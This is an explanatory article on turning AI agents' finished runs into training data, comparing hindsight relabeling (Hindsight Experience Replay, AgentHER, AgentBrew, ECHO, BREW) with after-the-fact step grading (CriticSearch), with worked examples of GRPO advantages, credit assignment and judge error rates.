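# Hindsight relabeling and after-the-fact grading of AI agents' real-world runs

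## Why the outcome of an agent's run says little about its steps

Hindsight relabeling and retrospective grading are two ways of turning an AI agent's finished work into training data. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to search, read files, run commands or send messages. It reads the result of each action and decides what to do next until it stops. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines the agent as the model together with its "harness", the program that gives the model context and carries out the actions it proposes.

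A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, including the request, the agent's actions, what the agent observed and how the attempt ended. Research papers usually call this a "trajectory". A step is one turn of the agent's loop, typically some reasoning followed by an action. Developers train agents mostly in simulators, where a program can check the result. In a deployment run, the agent works for a real user or in a live system, and the developer rarely has a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer to the task. The developer must instead rely on an outcome signal, which is any evidence available after a run of how it went. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two such signals from Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant. They are whether the agent's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied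 follow-up. Neither is a careful grade, since a busy user may keep a poor edit. Some signals also arrive late. Xu and colleagues point out that work is not always finished when it is delivered, because other people must still approve it or a later event reopens it.

A user asks a purchasing agent to find a supplier that sells a certain part for less than 10 euros. In ten steps, the agent searches and finds seven suppliers, looks up each one's price, compares the prices correctly, and recommends the cheapest supplier, which charges 10.20 euros. Because that price is above the cap, the outcome signal is a failure. This is a fair grade for the whole run but a wrong one for the look-ups, and it doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. Perhaps an eighth supplier sells the part for 9.50 euros and the agent stopped searching too soon, or perhaps nobody sells it for less than 10 euros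 and no agent could have succeeded.

### How a run becomes training data

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects runs worth copying and trains the model to imitate them, making it more likely to produce the same text in the same situation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, expresses several training methods in one formula. Each method multiplies the contribution of each token (a word or fragment of a word) to the training update by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, that coefficient is 1 for every token of every example. When the examples are an agent's own runs, the developer uses the outcome only to decide which runs to include. This keeps the mistakes in successful runs and discards the correct steps in failed ones, such as the seven correct look-ups.

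Reinforcement learning works from rewards. The model attempts a task, a checker or a user's reaction supplies a number (often 1 for success and 0 for failure), and training raises the probability of what the model did in rewarded attempts and lowers it for the others. Many developers do this with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt against the group:

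advantage of a run = (reward of the run − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Suppose two of the purchasing agent's eight attempts find a supplier below the cap. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful run has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed run has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58.

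GRPO applies that one number to every token the model wrote during the run. In the ten-step run, the search, each of the seven correct look-ups, the comparison and the recommendation all get −0.58. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) start from this uniform treatment in *Self-Credit*, their work on training agents. Variants of GRPO change the number but still apply it to every token. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for rewards of 0 and 1, the variant Dr. GRPO differs in leaving out the division, so every step of the failed run would get −0.25.

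This is less crude than it looks, because the advantages within a group add up to zero. If all eight attempts open with the same search, that search receives two upward pushes of 1.73 and six downward pushes of 0.58, which nearly cancel (not exactly, because the original formula also adjusts for the length of each output). Training therefore changes the model based on the differences between successful and failed runs, and it unfairly penalizes good steps that happened to occur mostly in failed runs. If only the ten-step run consulted the seventh supplier, the model becomes less likely to consult it next time, however sensible that was.

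Comparison within a group also requires that the attempts have different outcomes. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For a task with success rate p and a group of G attempts, Bay and Yearick give the probability of identical outcomes as p^G + (1 − p)^G. An agent that meets the cap one time in twenty would therefore produce a useless group of eight about 66 percent of the time. Using measured solve rates for some 215,000 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would have identical outcomes. In deployment, a real user generally makes a request only once, so the developer would have to stage the other seven attempts.

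### Credit assignment

Working out which steps of a run caused its result is the problem of credit assignment. It has an exact form. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, stop a finished run at some step, restore the files and the conversation as they stood, and let the agent continue from there many times. The fraction of continuations that succeed is the value of that point in the run. The contribution of a step to a failure is the value just before the step minus the value just after it:

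drop at step t = V(before step t) − V(after step t)

Over a failed run, the drops in the agent's chance of success add up to its chance at the start. Suppose the purchasing agent succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, and still succeeds in a quarter when restarted after the comparison, because it may still look for an eighth supplier. After the recommendation, its chance is zero. The recommendation then accounts for the whole loss of 0.25 and the nine steps before it for none, whereas GRPO penalized all ten equally.

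Shen and colleagues use the measure to separate causes from symptoms. In a coding run, a failing test at step 40 may be a symptom of a wrong diagnosis that the agent adopted at step 12. The measure is hard to compute. One curve of values took 331 continuations on average, and the researchers could reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, even though the tasks ran in containers built for replay. Deployment runs are even harder to replay. For example, a supplier may have changed its prices since the run, and an email the agent sent can't be taken back. For most real work, then, a developer can only estimate how much credit each step deserves.

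*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how poorly a run's outcome estimates whether its steps were correct. People labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. The runs came from four sets of tasks, and each set included both successful and failed runs.

| Task set | Correct steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
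| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| GAIA (research with web tools) | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL (calls to software tools) | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench (long service conversations) | 47.3% | 8.0% |

The outcome of a run does track the quality of its steps on average, with 80.9 to 91.8 percent of steps correct in successful runs. But it is a poor guide to individual steps, especially in failed runs, where a quarter to nearly two thirds of the steps deserved no penalty. Those figures probably understate the good work in failed runs, because Fan and colleagues also count as wrong every later step that depends on an error, even a competent one, until the agent corrects the mistake.

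Agents can make errors and recover from them, so *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "error" for a bad step and "failure" for the final outcome. When the run succeeds, rewarding only the outcome reinforces the error along with the recovery. Failed runs can also contain useful actions, and *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes that passing the final reward back to every step may suppress them, as happens to the seven look-ups.

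A signal is sparse when it gives one verdict for a whole run, and dense when it labels each step. As runs get longer, a sparse signal's single verdict has to cover more decisions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives typical sizes. A school-level mathematics problem takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens. Simulated household or shopping tasks take 5 to 20 turns. Repairing a real software project takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. In a run that long, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. The software-repair runs that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 61 steps.

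In one passage, Zhang estimates that the signal per action falls roughly a hundredfold in a run of 100 turns. A later passage in the same survey rejects any universal multiplier, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the updates for different steps correlate. The later passage is more reliable, but the qualitative point still holds that the outcome of a long run gives only a weak signal about each action. Early choices are also hard to judge because their consequences may appear only many turns later, after much else has happened.

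Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the announcement of a coding model, describes the final reward as "a noisy signal for where it went wrong". In its example, the model calls a tool that does not exist, receives an error message, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The bad call hardly affects the final reward, so training on that reward does little to discourage it. Cursor kept the reward for the whole run, but also inserted a short hint at the faulty turn and trained the model toward the behavior that the hint produced.

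Denser signals can improve an agent's results. Yin and colleagues had the agent cite the earlier turns it considered important, checked those citations against the other runs in the group, and gave the confirmed turns more weight. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, the smaller of their two main models scored 8.5 percentage points above the strongest rival method. The test set has 83 questions, so the gap is about seven questions. Every training question also had a known answer, which deployment runs usually lack.

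### Judges and their errors

When no program can check a step, developers often use a judge, a language model that grades runs or steps. Its grades depend on what it is shown and what it is instructed to look for. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares two kinds of judge for a customer-support agent. An outcome judge reads only the final answer and grades whether it resolves the request. A step judge reads the whole run, checks each step against the prescribed procedure and reports the first that went wrong. It is instructed to fail a run that reaches the right answer the wrong way.

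A judge can err in two ways. Its false positive rate is how often it approves what is bad, and its false negative rate is how often it rejects what is good. The discrimination index J combines them:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A perfect judge has a J of 1, an uninformative one has a J of 0, and one whose verdicts mislead has a J below 0. If a judge approves 30 percent of bad steps and rejects 10 percent of good ones, J is 0.6, which is also the gap between the 90 percent of good steps and the 30 percent of bad steps it approves. J therefore measures how much of the real difference between good and bad steps is left in the judge's labels. A judge can have high accuracy even if its labels don't separate good steps from bad ones. In the successful BFCL runs that Fan and colleagues collected, 91.8 percent of the steps were correct, so a judge that approved every step would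 be 91.8 percent accurate with a J of 0.

J counts mistakes from any source, including two biases that come from knowing how the run ended. Outcome bias is rating a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Hindsight bias is overestimating, once the result is known, how predictable it was. In the purchasing example, the recommended supplier might instead quote 9.80 euros and then raise the price to 10.20 overnight. A grader with outcome bias would mark down the recommendation because the order came in above the cap, and one with hindsight bias would add that the agent should have seen the increase coming. An experimenter can look for both biases by showing the ending to only some graders.

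Zhang points out that an agent sees only part of its environment, so an action that looks bad afterwards may have been the best choice given what the agent knew. A sound method would distinguish poor decisions from missing information and from reasonable attempts to learn something. In Zhang's assessment, most current methods do not attempt this and assign credit by outcome.

Developers deal with the sparse signal in three ways. Hindsight relabeling replaces the run's original goal with the one it actually reached. The purchasing run becomes a successful answer to the request "find a supplier below 10.50 euros", and all ten steps become examples worth imitating. Retrospective grading keeps the original goal and has a judge score each step once the end of the run is known, so the look-ups might score well and the recommendation badly. The third way is to use only the outcome and average out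 its noise over many runs, as Jackson and colleagues do with the reactions of Cursor's users. The weaker the signal, the more runs this takes.

Relabeling a run and having a judge grade its steps both give the model more to learn from, but both can also teach it something false. Relabeling pairs the run with a request that no user made, and the judge may grade a step by how the run ended. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about computing each step's credit from rewards alone, because what follows a step also depends on later actions and on chance. Its method therefore relies less on a step's own estimate where chance dominates. People who use only the outcome disagree with those who add relabeling or grading about whether the added signal outweighs the added error.

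## The case for relabeling failed runs with the goals they reached

A run fails only in relation to the request that started it. The purchasing agent's same ten steps would have satisfied a user whose cap was 10.50 euros. Supporters of hindsight relabeling conclude that many failed runs are correct demonstrations of some other task, and that discarding them wastes good data.

The case for relabeling is strongest when outcome rewards provide little training signal. A GRPO group of eight failed attempts teaches the model nothing, whereas relabeling could turn the same attempts into eight training examples. Relabeling also suits deployment because it doesn't require a second attempt at a request. It doesn't require a reference answer to the original request either, because the new request describes something the agent observably did. Weak agents produce the most runs to relabel, since an agent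 that succeeds one time in twenty produces nineteen failed runs for every successful one.

All of this relies on the fact that a request influences the agent's actions but not how the world responds to them. The seventh supplier charges the same price whether the cap is 10 euros or 10.50, so the record of the run is accurate under either request.

### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues made this argument for robots in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). In their example, a hockey player shoots at the net and the puck passes it on the right. A standard learning algorithm would conclude only that these movements don't score, and would learn little. But the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, and an algorithm can learn from that too.

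To exploit it, the researchers gave the agent's policy (the rule that chooses its next action) the goal as an input next to the current state. The reward was sparse:

reward = 0 if the new state satisfies the goal, otherwise −1

The agent stores each step in a memory called a replay buffer, as a record of the state, the action, the next state, the goal and the reward. Hindsight Experience Replay stores every step again with a goal the agent did reach in the same run, and recomputes the reward for that goal. In the simplest version, the new goal is the state in which the run ended. The agent trains on random samples of both the original and the relabeled records.

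Relabeling requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen, because an agent pursuing the new goal might have acted differently. GRPO is on-policy and learns from the model's own fresh attempts at a request. Relabeled runs are therefore better suited to supervised fine-tuning, which can use old data.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* first tested relabeling on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time in a row of 0s and 1s to match a random target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent exploring at random almost never reaches the target and receives only rewards of −1. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits. With relabeling, the same algorithm solved it with up to 50, because every run ends in some pattern and counts as a success once that pattern is made the goal.

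They then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a spot on a table, hitting a puck so it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm failed at all three without relabeling and solved them almost perfectly with it, although for the lifting task the researchers had to start half the training runs with the box already in the gripper. They also tried a denser reward based on the distance to the target. The algorithm then failed on every task, with or without relabeling, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all, probably because the reward penalized every push in the wrong direction. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with small random errors in its observations.

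The best substitute goals were states that the agent reached later in the same run, and only these taught the sliding task almost perfectly. States drawn at random from the whole of training worked worst. Four or eight relabeled records for each original one gave the best results. Performance fell at higher ratios because too few records with the original goals remained, so the method could supplement practice on real goals but not replace it.

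For a robot, a program can identify a goal that any state satisfies, such as having the box at its current position, and recompute the reward exactly. Nobody has such a program for a language agent's ten-step purchasing run. A language model has to write the new request, and something has to check that the run satisfies it.

### A first attempt with language models

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as the first to apply hindsight relabeling to language models. A model answers questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and a program compares each answer with the known one. When the answer is wrong, the program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", and the model trains on the answer paired with the new instruction. Although no user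 would want a wrong answer, the new pair is truthful, and the contrast between the two instructions gives the model information about what makes an answer correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. Accuracy averaged 67.7 percent, against 56.2 percent for imitating only the correct answers. Most of the gain came from a few tasks. Accuracy at following five objects through a series of swaps rose from 15.6 to 61.2 percent, while both methods scored 3.4 percent at sorting words. The relabeling also required a reference answer for every training question. In deployment, the method would therefore be able to use a failed run only after something else had identified the failure, which is the harder part of the problem.

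### AgentHER: writing a new request for a failed run

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) drops the reference answer and applies the idea to multi-step runs. Its example is much like the purchasing agent's run. The method processes a failed run in four stages.

The first stage sorts the failure into one of six types: incomplete, constraint violation, wrong result, tool error, hallucination or off-topic. It also decides whether the run contains anything worth recovering and assigns a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher when the errors are minor. Runs weighted below 0.3, such as those with invented observations or contradictory reasoning, are discarded. The second stage lists what the agent achieved and observed, and may include only facts from the record of the run.

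In the third stage, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads that list and writes a new request for which the run would count as a success. The request must sound like one from a real user, match the original in difficulty and contain only claims that the observations support. A second model from a different developer, Qwen2.5-72B, then compares the request with the full run. Both models' confidence scores must reach a threshold, which worked best at 0.5. The first model gets up to three tries. If none passes, the pipeline can still keep the best one if the first model's confidence reached 80 percent of the threshold, so a pair can enter the training set without passing the second model's check.

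The fourth stage turns each accepted pair of request and run into training data. One format is an ordinary example for supervised fine-tuning. Another is for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one example over another. Both DPO examples contain the same run, but the preferred one has the new request and the rejected one has the original request. Training then makes the run more likely under the request it satisfied and less likely under the one it failed. This brings back part of the problem that relabeling should solve, because the whole run becomes less likely under the original request, including the seven correct look-ups that are still useful when a user sets a cap of 10 euros.

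Ding used WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop, a forum and a software-project site. An agent collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 tasks, and the pipeline accepted 2,144 of the failed runs. Ding kept 200 other tasks for testing. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The table's last column shows how many accepted pairs human annotators judged invalid.

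| Training data or change to the method | Success on held-out tasks | Invalid pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.2% | n/a |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% | n/a |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% | n/a |
| Random requests attached to runs | 20.4% | n/a |
| Relabeling without the confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Relabeling without the first stage | 23.8% | 7.5% |
| Relabeling without DPO | 24.0% | 2.9% |
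| Relabeling without severity weights | 25.0% | 4.3% |
| Relabeling with one judge | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| Full method | 26.5% | 2.9% |

Relabeling raised one model's success rate by 8.7 percentage points over training on successes alone, or about 17 of the 200 tasks. The other three models gained between 7.6 and 8.4 points on the same tasks, and all four gained between 7.6 and 11.4 points on ToolBench, a benchmark of calls to software services. Ding repeated the training three times and the results varied by less than half a point, but that reflects only the randomness of training. A different set of 200 tasks could easily change the gain by several points.

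In the row with random requests, the model scored 2.6 points higher than the one trained on successes alone, even though attaching unrelated requests to runs should teach it nonsense. Close to a third of the gain therefore did not depend on the new request matching the run. A plausible explanation is that any additional run gives a small model practice in the format of web actions.

Bad labels did hurt performance. Without the confidence threshold, the share of invalid pairs rose from 2.9 to 15.0 percent and success fell from 26.5 to 22.3 percent, still 4.5 points above training on successes. But these comparisons do not isolate the effect of label noise, because each change also altered which runs the model saw. Removing the severity weights produced fewer invalid pairs than using a single judge (4.3 against 5.9 percent) but a worse result.

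Ding also gives a formula for how much noise the method can bear. If a share p of the pairs is valid, each valid pair brings a gain Δ and each invalid one does harm ε:

expected gain = p × Δ − (1 − p) × ε

With p at 0.971, the gain would disappear only if an invalid pair did more than 33 times as much harm as a valid one does good. Ding calls this a plausibility argument. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so it doesn't cover systematic mistakes that the model can learn as a pattern.

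#### How good the new labels were

For the human check, three doctoral students read 200 sampled pairs of new request and run from each benchmark and decided whether each run correctly and completely demonstrated the request. They did not see the original request or the judges' confidence. Of the 137 WebArena pairs that both models had accepted, the students found four invalid, so 97.1 percent were valid. A sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of invalid pairs between about 1 and 7 percent. At 7 percent, the factor of 33 in Ding's formula falls to about 13. Of the 169 pairs that a single judge had accepted, the students found ten invalid, so the claim that a second model halved the noise is based on only a few invalid pairs.

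These counts also give the single judge's discrimination index, J. Of the 200 pairs, the judge accepted 159 valid and 10 invalid ones, and rejected 12 valid and 19 invalid ones. Its false positive rate was therefore 34 percent (10 of 29) and its false negative rate 7 percent (12 of 171), so J was about 0.59. The labels were cleaner than J might suggest because 171 of the 200 proposed pairs were already valid. If the 137 pairs come from the same sample, adding the second model cut the false positive rate to 14 percent but raised the false negative rate to 22 percent, so J rose only to about 0.64.

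One of the two worked examples in the paper contains an error that both models missed. A user asked for all open issues in a software project that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. The agent retrieved 11 open issues, filtered them for recent updates and got 8, then reported 8 open issues, "all recent, no stale issues found". Ding classes this as a search for something that did not exist. But 3 of the 11 issues in the printed record failed the filter, so the agent had probably found the stale issues and then misread its own result. The new request asks for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it, with confidence scores of 0.86 and 0.91, because the agent had retrieved 11 issues, although its final answer mentions only 8. Training on this pair therefore teaches the model to give an incomplete answer.

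In the other example, a user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open on Sundays after 9 pm and had a vegan menu. The agent found a well-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and the new request left out the star and the opening time. Relabeling a constraint violation generally means removing the condition that the agent failed to meet. Training on such runs gives the model more examples of good searching, but none of meeting the removed condition or of telling a user that nothing meets it.

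Andrychowicz and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that relabeling works as an implicit curriculum, because the goals an agent reaches by accident are easy at first and become harder as the agent improves. Ding tested whether something similar happens with language agents by letting the trained model collect new failures, relabeling them and training again. Success rose from 26.5 percent after the first round to 27.9 after the second and 28.2 after the third, while the share of failures that the pipeline could use fell from 71.5 to 66.0 percent. Ding attributes this drop to more capable models producing failures that are harder to relabel, so the method seems to help weak agents most and to run out of usable failures as they improve.

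Relabeling might also fill the training data with whatever the agent does most often, though Ding's results are some evidence against this. Ding sorted requests by meaning into 18 clusters. The 2,144 relabeled requests covered 14 clusters, and the 500 successful ones covered 11. Three clusters (comparing price ranges, searching across domains, and retrieving items under conditions) appeared only among the relabeled requests. However, a larger sample would cover more clusters anyway, and the comparison does not show whether the new requests resemble what users ask for.

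Gains also varied by type of failure. Relabeling incomplete runs added 11.0 points on WebArena and relabeling constraint violations added 9.6, but relabeling tool errors added only 2.0, since a run that crashes early leaves little to relabel.

*AgentHER* is a single-author preprint, and its runs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that Ding chose because it was weak and failed in varied ways. Agents built on current models fail less often and in different ways. The paper's figures also contain at least one error. Ding puts the cost of a fine-tuning run at $4.20, but the stated inputs, 4.4 hours on eight processors at $1.05 an hour each, come to about $37. The $2.98 figure for relabeling 3,000 runs is more consistent and supports the claim that relabeling is cheap compared with collecting new runs. The main result needs independent replication, ideally with a stronger agent.

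### AgentBrew: weighting the steps of a relabeled run

A relabeled run can still contain useless steps. If the agent made a malformed query before it found the suppliers, an agent trained to imitate the run would learn that query too. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines relabeling with a separate weight for each step. It covers three applications that an agent operates through software tools: GitHub for code, Notion for notes and documents, and the database PostgreSQL. It assumes that the developer has no ready-made tasks, no program to check results and no simulator.

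The agent, built on Qwen3-32B, first explored each application and proposed tasks that referred to things that existed there. It then attempted each task once, which gave about 8,500 runs across the three applications. Lyu and colleagues discarded runs that hit the step limit and kept the rest without checking whether they had succeeded.

Next, they removed the agent's written reasoning from each run and left only the tool calls and the application's responses. The agent wrote its reasoning with the original task in mind and may have claimed progress where the application returned an error. The same model then edited the original task until the record supported it. They told the model to delete subtasks that the agent didn't complete and to avoid words such as "all" or "each" unless successful operations backed them up.

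The weights come from a measure of surprise. Let L(t) be the average negative log-probability per word fragment that the model assigns to the text of the inferred task after reading the first t steps, with L(0) for no steps. A low L(t) means that the task is easy to guess from what the agent has done so far. The credit of step t is the amount by which that step lowers the surprise:

credit(t) = L(t − 1) − L(t)

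weight(t) = 2 × max(credit(t), 0) ÷ largest credit in the run

Suppose the surprise starts at 3.0 and falls to 2.2 after the search for suppliers and to 1.8 after the first price look-up. A malformed query then raises it to 1.9, and a second look-up lowers it to 1.7. The credits are 0.8, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, so the weights are 2, 1, 0 and 0.5. Fine-tuning uses each step's weight as the coefficient for its tokens, instead of the 1 that ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives every token. The model is therefore trained most strongly to imitate the search and not at all to imitate the malformed query.

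The credits add up to the total drop in surprise over the run, like the drops in value that Shen and colleagues measured. But AgentBrew needs no restarts, because it measures how much a step reveals about the task instead of how much the step helped complete it. These two amounts can differ. For example, after two or three price look-ups the task is easy to guess, so the remaining look-ups would get almost no credit, even though the comparison is only right if the agent consults all seven suppliers. Lyu and colleagues concede that their measure may miss causal effects when the actions in a run depend heavily on one another.

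The table below gives results on tasks from existing benchmarks, which use programs to check completion. The second row shows the effect of imitating all the runs with their original tasks, and the third shows the effect of imitating only the runs that a language model judged successful.

| Qwen3-32B after | GitHub | Notion | PostgreSQL | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.7% | 3.6% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
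| All runs, original tasks | 14.2% | 7.1% | 9.5% | 10.3% |
| Judge-approved runs only | 17.8% | 0% | 19.0% | 12.3% |
| AgentBrew | 21.4% | 14.2% | 23.8% | 18.2% |

AgentBrew's reported average of 18.2 percent is clearly higher than the 12.3 percent for judge-approved runs, but the figures are small and one of them is wrong. AgentBrew's three results actually average 19.8 percent. The reported average would fit if the PostgreSQL figure were 19.0, but then AgentBrew would only have matched the judge-approved runs there. The percentages also fit test sets of 28, 28 and 21 tasks. If those were the sizes, AgentBrew completed 14 or 15 of 77 tasks, the model that imitated judge-approved runs completed 9, and the untrained model completed 7.

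A second measure gives partial credit for partly completed tasks, which makes it more informative when so few tasks succeed. AgentBrew averaged 58.7 out of 100 on this measure, compared with 49.0 for the untrained model and 48.4 for the model trained on judge-approved runs. The judge did particularly badly on Notion, where it rejected nearly every run and left too little data to train on.

Together, several of the paper's experiments on Notion compare what relabeling and weighting each contributed. The first number in each cell is the share of tasks completed and the second is the partial-credit score.

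| | Equal weight for every step | Weights from credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 7.1% / 59.8 | 7.1% / 65.6 |
| Inferred task | 10.7% / 61.6 | 14.2% / 70.1 |

The effect of relabeling is clearest with weighting (right-hand column), where using the inferred task raised completion from two tasks to four and the partial score by 4.5 points. With equal weights, relabeling added one task and 1.8 points. Weighting raised the partial score more than relabeling did, by 5.8 points with the original task and 8.5 with the inferred one. In this test, the two techniques worked better together than either did alone. Their ranking is tentative because the test covered only 28 tasks from one application.

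Lyu and colleagues also found that adding lower-quality runs helped. They had GPT-5 rank the Notion runs by how well each matched its original task, and trained on growing shares of the list. The partial score rose from 61.7 with the best 15 percent to 70.1 with all of them. This supports the main argument for relabeling, that even poor runs contain usable steps.

The weights also protect against badly inferred tasks, but less than the researchers claim. If the inferred task doesn't match the run, no step makes the task much easier to guess, so all the raw credits are low. GPT-5's classification of pairs as well or badly matched supports this. But the weight formula divides by the largest credit in the same run, so the best step gets a weight of 2 however small its credit was. A badly matched run loses its influence on training only if none of its steps earns a positive credit.

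Another gap is that the model learns to produce reasoning it originally wrote for a different task. Lyu and colleagues remove the reasoning before inferring the task, but they train the model on each step's reasoning along with its tool call. Low weights suppress some of this mismatched reasoning, and the researchers argue that steps with high credit tend to have reasoning that agrees with what the agent did.

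*AgentBrew* cites *AgentHER* as related work but does not test against it, and the two papers' results aren't comparable because their models, tasks and training data all differ.

### Rewriting the steps, or running the new task

AgentHER and AgentBrew change the request and leave the agent's actions as they were. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, which rewrites the actions too. A language model reads a finished run, lists every goal it can infer how to reach from what the run revealed, and writes an improved sequence of steps for each. From the purchasing run, it might infer how to get a quote from the fourth supplier and write a two-step procedure that goes there directly. ECHO stores these procedures as notes for the agent's later attempts and doesn't retrain the model.

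This rewriting extracts more from a run than relabeling does, since one failure can yield several goals, including goals the agent never reached. But the new steps never took place. When only the request changes, the observations in the run are still evidence of what the world returned, whereas a rewritten procedure rests on the language model's guess. Hu and colleagues warn that ECHO may store a very short procedure early on and make later attempts ineffective. Ding used ECHO's rewritten runs as training data, and the 7B model scored 21.6 percent on WebArena, compared with 17.8 percent for training on successes and 26.5 percent for AgentHER. Hu and colleagues designed ECHO for another purpose and Ding adapted it, so this result is weak evidence about ECHO as they built it.

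In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), a language model writes a new task that fits what the agent did, and the agent then attempts that task afresh. The lessons go into a knowledge base that the agent can consult. According to the paper, a failed run supports only the lesson that an approach does not work, but when the same behavior passes under a new task, it supports the lesson that a certain procedure succeeds on tasks of that kind. Across three ways of searching for a good knowledge base, relabeling improved every reported result, by 0.7 to 6.3 points. The second attempt tests the new label against the environment, but it requires an environment in which the agent can safely try again. A deployed purchasing agent, for example, would have to contact real suppliers on behalf of a made-up user.

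None of these experiments used real users' logs. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained in a simulator, Zhang and colleagues used benchmark questions, and Ding had an old model attempt benchmark tasks. Lyu and colleagues came closest, because their agent worked in real applications, but it set its own tasks in workspaces that the researchers had filled with public code, free templates and open databases. The researchers name real users' logs as future work.

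Such logs would differ in ways that matter for relabeling. Users make requests with conditions that matter to them, and dropping a condition may produce a request that nobody makes. A deployed agent's actions also have consequences. If an agent sends a confidential quote to the wrong customer, a faithful relabeling produces the request "send this quote to that customer", which the run satisfies. AgentHER's first stage discards catastrophic misuse of tools, but it relies on a model or a list of keywords to recognize misuse, and the record of a successfully sent email may show no sign of an error.

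## The case for grading each step once the outcome is known

Relabeling gives up the request that the user actually made. Retrospective grading keeps it, so the purchasing agent's cap of 10 euros still counts.

A finished run contains evidence that nobody had while it was under way. When the purchasing agent ran its first search, no observer could have known whether seven suppliers would be enough. Ten steps later, it was clear that none of the seven was cheap enough. Similarly, a sensible query may turn out to have returned only irrelevant pages, and an odd one may have found the fact on which the answer depends. A judge that grades afterwards can read these results instead of having to predict them, as a judge grading each step as it happens would. Reading is also easier than doing the work, so a model that couldn't have found a cheaper supplier might still recognize which searches found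 nothing useful.

Grading also takes much less compute than measuring credit by restarting the run many times, as Shen and colleagues did. A judge reads the record once and takes no actions in the outside world, so it can grade runs that nobody could replay.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *CriticSearch* for agents that answer questions by searching. They want the judge to have "privileged information", meaning the later turns of the run and the reference answer, neither of which the agent had when it acted. In deployment, a log always contains the later turns but rarely contains a reference answer, yet much of the evidence for retrospective grading comes from judges that had both.

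### Marking each step good or bad

The agent in *CriticSearch* may search a copy of Wikipedia up to four times before it answers. After each attempt, a judge model receives the question, the whole run and the reference answer, and marks each search good (1) or bad (0). A search is good if it contributed to the final answer or returned partly useful information. It is bad if it repeated an earlier search, returned redundant information, pointed in the wrong direction or was too unclear to find the right pages. The judge is a ready-made model about the same size as the agent, and it stays fixed during training.

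One question was whether Lloyd Corrigan or Percy Adlon began working in films first. An agent trained only on outcomes answered correctly, but it searched for Corrigan's date again after its first search had returned it, and it ended with an unnecessary search comparing the two men. An outcome reward reinforces all of these searches equally. The agent trained with the judge's marks reached the same answer in two searches.

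Zhang and colleagues turn the marks into training signal by sharing one unit of credit among the good searches of a run and mixing the result with the ordinary GRPO advantage:

turn advantage of a search = its mark ÷ (number of good searches in the run + ε)

combined advantage = α × turn advantage + (1 − α) × GRPO advantage

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero when every search is bad. The weight α worked best at 0.25, the lowest of the three values tested.

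The correction is small. Suppose the judge marks the purchasing agent's search and seven look-ups as good. Each gets a turn advantage of 1/8, or 0.125. With a GRPO advantage of −0.58 for the failed run, the combined advantage is 0.25 × 0.125 + 0.75 × (−0.58), or about −0.40. The comparison and the recommendation, which get no turn advantage, end up at about −0.43. Training therefore still makes the correct look-ups less likely, and penalizes them almost as much as the recommendation. Because all the good searches in a run share one unit of credit, the correction also shrinks as runs get longer.

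The marks matter most when every attempt in a group fails. The GRPO advantages are then all zero, apart from the effect of a small reward for correct formatting, but the marks still push the model toward the good searches.

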